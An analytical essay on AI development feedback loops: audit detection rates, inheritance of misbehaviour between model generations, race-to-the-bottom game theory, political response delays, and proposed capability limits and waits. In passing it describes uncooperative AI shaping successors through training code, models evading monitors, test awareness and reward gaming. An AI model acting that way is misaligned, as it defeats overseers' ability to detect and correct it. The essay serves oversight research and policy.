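The most useful thing they could check may be how much each audit missed. EleutherAI proposes applying audits of different ages to models of different ages. Its reasoning is that the share of misbehaviour an audit detects depends on how good the audit is (m) and how hard the model is to observe (e):

share detected = m / (m + e)

For an old model, e no longer changes, so as audits improve and m grows, the share of misbehaviour detected approaches 100 per cent. If m and e both start at 1, the first audit detects half of the misbehaviour, an audit four times as good detects 80 per cent, and one nine times as good detects 90 per cent. The observed rate should therefore rise and then level off near the true rate.

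This invented example assumes a true rate of 4 per cent for all three models. Audits improve as in the last paragraph, and models become harder to observe at the same pace.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit | 2027 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 2026 model | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 2027 model | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

A company that audited each model only when it came out would report 2 per cent every year. If it used the 2025 audit throughout, it would report a fall from 2 to 0.4 per cent, even though its models' conduct hadn't improved. A falling score on a fixed audit is therefore weak evidence of progress, and so are the falling scores on Anthropic's cards.

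Interpreting those numbers requires later audits. Suppose the company reported 2 per cent from its audits in both 2025 and 2026, and the results of later audits of the 2025 model level off at 4 per cent. The 2025 audit must then have caught half of the misbehaviour. If the results for the 2026 model also level off at 4 per cent, the 2026 audit caught half as well, and detection kept pace. If they level off at 8 per cent, the 2026 audit caught only a quarter, so detection fell behind and conduct got worse. If they level off at 2 per cent, the 2026 audit caught almost everything and conduct improved.

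If results keep rising, we know only that the true rate is higher than the latest figure. If they level off, the audits may have found the true rate, or they may have stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore also wants evidence that the newest audits still find things in newer models that older audits missed. Anthropic's cards show scores for the same model still rising, which suggests that audits haven't yet found the true rate.

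A new audit may also include situations that an old model never encountered in use. To keep the comparison fair, EleutherAI would test each model on a representative sample of the work it did. Companies would have to save the models, the audits and the surrounding software. They would also need some record of the web pages that agents consulted, which is difficult to keep.

The method's worst flaw is delay. On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after parity. If an audit series takes two years to level off, it will give an answer only after that point, and a faster takeoff would make the problem worse. Using older, better-tested systems for AI development would partly remedy this, but would slow development somewhat.

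### Whether misbehaviour passes to successors

Better audits would show how common misbehaviour is, but the oversight loop depends on how much of it carries over into later systems, and very little is known about that. In Google DeepMind's audits, misbehaviour that could carry over was so rare that it was difficult to measure. If it stays that rare, the uncooperative share would remain well below even the 1.5 per cent that EleutherAI calculates by assuming that a tenth of misbehaviour carries over.

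Researchers have shown that traits can pass from one model to another through training data. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that leading models could not yet copy themselves and keep running without human help, but that result is old and covers only self-copying. An AI that never copied itself could still influence its successors through the training code it writes.

A single experiment is unlikely to establish the rate, because it depends on conditions inside real companies and on the most effective route that uncooperative AI finds. Researchers can trace real failures to their causes, which gives realistic evidence, but only after the failures have happened. They could also give a model a harmless quirk, have it help build a small successor, and compare that successor with one built with help from an identical model without the quirk. This would measure accidental inheritance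 fairly well, but it would reveal much less about an AI that was trying to influence its successor.

EleutherAI makes one prediction that companies could check. If oversight efforts don't change, it expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to bend upwards as AI takes over more of AI development. Better audits or harder tasks could also cause an upward bend, so it would be strong evidence of inheritance only if investigators could trace particular kinds of misbehaviour from one model to the next.

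## How competition, trust and regulation change the loops

A company whose audits are falling behind its models can pause development until the audits catch up. The competitive disadvantage of pausing depends on how far its rivals advance in the meantime, and therefore on the shape of the growth curve.

### How growth changes the gap between rivals

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, 0.1 units of time later. The table shows the leader's level as a multiple of the rival's.

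| Time | Linear growth, 1 + t | Exponential growth, e^t | Singular growth, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 6 |

If a rival stays a fixed time behind the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's stays constant under exponential growth but keeps rising under singular growth.

Minimum cycle times make singular growth unlikely, but faster exponential growth also widens the gap between leading developers and their rivals. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a four-month delay leaves a 1.4-fold gap in efficiency. If progress were ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would be 39-fold. However, rivals might also copy faster, and laboratories that learn from one another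 speed up each other's progress.

The leader also loses more of its advantage by pausing later, even if it stays ahead. On the singular curve, suppose the leader pauses for 0.05 units of time, half its lead. If it pauses at t = 0.5, it ends up 1.10 times as far along as its rival instead of 1.22 times. At t = 0.9, the same pause leaves it 1.5 times as far along instead of 3 times.

### Leads, secrecy and trust

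According to Chan and colleagues, checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals that expect this might threaten or attack before the lead becomes decisive. They also have reason to hurry and to hide their own progress, which makes the first state more suspicious. This reinforcing loop can start before anyone has a large lead. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of technology, or advances that help defenders more than attackers, could preserve the balance.

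Companies have a milder version of this problem. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". A company that can't see its rivals' precautions may assume they take few and cut back on its own.

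There is little public evidence on whether competition reduces spending on safety. Anthropic calculated that safety work took 6 per cent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Regular figures from several companies could reveal a trend, which this single figure can't.

The public also has reasons for distrust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower capability gains, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Washington Post, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that both companies went on releasing more advanced models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but most of that acceleration happened before Amodei's appeal, so it isn't evidence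 that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, using that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

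A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because a success by this team is worth e more than a success by a rival, and either AI works with probability s. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

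s = µ / (en)

or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When every team knows every capability, the best team always wins. It cuts safety just far enough that the second-best team wouldn't gain by undercutting it. If Δ is the difference in capability between the two, then

s = Δ / e

again with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. The next table applies their formulas to four examples.

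| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, and so do leaders who know that a rival is close. Knowing only their own capability is not always safer for teams than knowing everyone's. It is more dangerous in the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal.

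In the formula s = Δ/e, the leader's level of caution (s) rises with the size of its lead (Δ) and falls with the enmity between teams (e). A steeper growth curve could therefore help or hurt. It could widen the lead, but it could also raise enmity if second place comes to mean permanent weakness. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and those are the values to worry about between hostile states.

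Publishing data on AI progress could still reduce risk, despite the information result. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and trust lowers enmity. With two teams and a µ of 2, going from private to public information raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent at full enmity. If openness also halves enmity, the risk falls to 23 per cent. In this example, publication reduces risk if it makes rivals sufficiently less hostile, but the model can't predict whether it will.

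The model is very simple. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, one reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, so cutting precautions could slow them down. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release a series of systems and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its choices are. In practice, the team that most underestimates the danger may take the fewest precautions, which would make the outcome worse than the formulas predict.

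Companies can also compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, he asks them to tell those companies which safety practice drew them, and he says the companies then become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to join both races. Thezvi believes even the best safety practices are inadequate, in which case improving them doesn't make up for drawing more companies into the race to superintelligence.

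### Brakes that act too late

Outside the companies, the main balancing loop is political. AI causes harm, the public gets angry, legislators respond, and the new rules slow development or make it safer. Each step takes time, and some of the pressure may be lost between steps.

In a simple model of this loop, C is AI capability, B is the strength of the controls on it, and D = C − B is the uncontrolled part. Capability grows in proportion to D because controls hold back the rest. Controls also grow in proportion to D, because uncontrolled AI is what alarms people:

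dC/dt = gD and dB/dt = bD

Subtracting one from the other gives dD/dt = (g − b)D. The outcome therefore depends on whether society turns uncontrolled capability into controls faster than AI turns it into more capability. The table starts from C = 1 and B = 0, with time in years.

| Speed of AI growth (g) | Speed of response (b) | What happens to capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Levels off at 2 |
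| 2 | 2 | Grows by 2 units a year without limit |
| 3 | 2 | Grows exponentially |

The political response is the same in all three rows. It would eventually stop AI growth at one speed but fails at twice that speed.

Even when controls grow fast enough to stop capability from growing, a delay raises the level at which it stops. If g is 1 and b is 2, but controls start to grow only after a year, capability levels off at 5.4 instead of 2. After a two-year delay, it levels off at 14.8. If AI progress also speeds up during the delay, b may no longer be large enough. On the curve A = 1/(1 − t), if legislators start drafting a law when A reaches 2 and it takes 0.4 units of time to come into force, A has reached 10 by then. If it takes 0.5, the law doesn't come into force before A becomes infinite.

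These numbers are invented, and larger simulations of AI politics have little more evidence behind them. They use quantities such as public grievance and political pressure, which nobody measures on a common scale, so modellers set them largely by judgement. The simulations may also treat incidents as a steady flow, although one shocking event can produce laws quickly. Researchers can use such models to identify which delays matter, but not to forecast when a political response would start to slow AI development.

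Regulation can also weaken as AI grows, because richer companies can spend more on lobbying and voluntary promises can make binding laws seem less urgent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial pressure but asks why the industry should regulate itself, especially on terms proposed by the company that was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much stronger regulation and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

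### Preparing measures in advance

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures before an intelligence explosion and activate them as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow. Their many proposed measures act on different links in the feedback loops.

| Measure | Link it would act on |
|---|---|
| Companies report how much research AI does, how fast efficiency improves and how they divide research spending | From events inside companies to government awareness, in the political loop |
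| Governments write emergency plans for extreme AI progress | From awareness to action, in the political loop |
| Companies must show adequate monitoring before continuing to use AI for research | From a new model to its use in research, in the research loop |
| Governments limit how much capability may rise in a given period | From better methods to more capable models, in the research loop |
| Companies report how they oversee AI researchers, and any incidents | From misbehaviour to its discovery and repair, in the oversight loop |
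| States share information about incidents and agree on ways to verify limits | From one state's progress to another's fear of it, in the loop between rivals |

Reporting is useful because it shortens the political delay and shows which stronger measures are necessary, but it doesn't slow AI directly. Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure.

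Chan and colleagues warn that a government with stronger powers could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. That would widen the favourite's lead and remove a check on the government. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, which would be much more precise than shutting the data centres down.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

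The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. On OpenAI's main test data, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Another model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

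A perplexity limit would constrain the step in the research loop where better training methods produce more capable models. It would also make that step depend on the oversight loop, because capability could pass the limit only after monitoring had improved. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could make many discoveries about pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI's help with alignment and monitoring would keep up.

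Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The main one is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

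| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. The limit could then slow one path in the research loop while making the oversight loop worse. Anthropic's models with more pre-training have scored better on the company's automated tests for misalignment, though Kaplan cautions that these models' greater awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

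This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using it alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity may still be better than a limit on training compute. A METR employee, quoted in a personal capacity in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss.

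OpenAI has a partial answer to the gap after pre-training. In September, Altman said the company now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capabilities significantly, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Such a requirement acts on the same link as a perplexity limit, but later in training.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures. Benchmarks run after all training would apply to the link from methods to capability. Embedded auditors and tests of whether models can evade monitoring would apply to the part of the oversight loop that detects misbehaviour. Tracking how much AI speeds up research would show how strong the link from capability back to research has become. Companies would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

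### A minimum wait between generations

Amodei had proposed such a wait four days earlier as part of a possible law. Common Dreams reports that it would last 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has meanwhile adopted an experimental 14-day wait and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A single six-week delay moves the growth curve six weeks later without changing its shape, but a wait after every model lengthens every turn of the research loop. The table uses Burtsev's limit from the section on cycle times, with a reproduction number of 1.5, to show the most that an extra gain in capability could grow in a year.

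| Wait after each model | If a cycle otherwise takes six months | If a cycle otherwise takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3-fold | 130-fold |
| 14 days | 2.1-fold | 28-fold |
| 60 days | 1.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

The wait would slow development only slightly while cycles are long, but very much once they become short, which is when the research loop is most dangerous. It would also give people more time to find and repair faults before a new model influences the next one. Its weakness is that companies could keep improving their tools, or use older models, during the wait.

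Verification is a bigger problem for now. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training date and can't see when training starts, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Evaluators with access similar to employees' could check both the timing and the exemptions, provided that their access covers the company's computer use as well as its models.

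No such evaluator works in every country's laboratories. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and Altman considers international coordination the clearest case where OpenAI needs governments' help. A mandatory wait in one country would slow that country's research loop and reduce its lead. If rivals couldn't verify the wait, they would have little reason to slow down in return.
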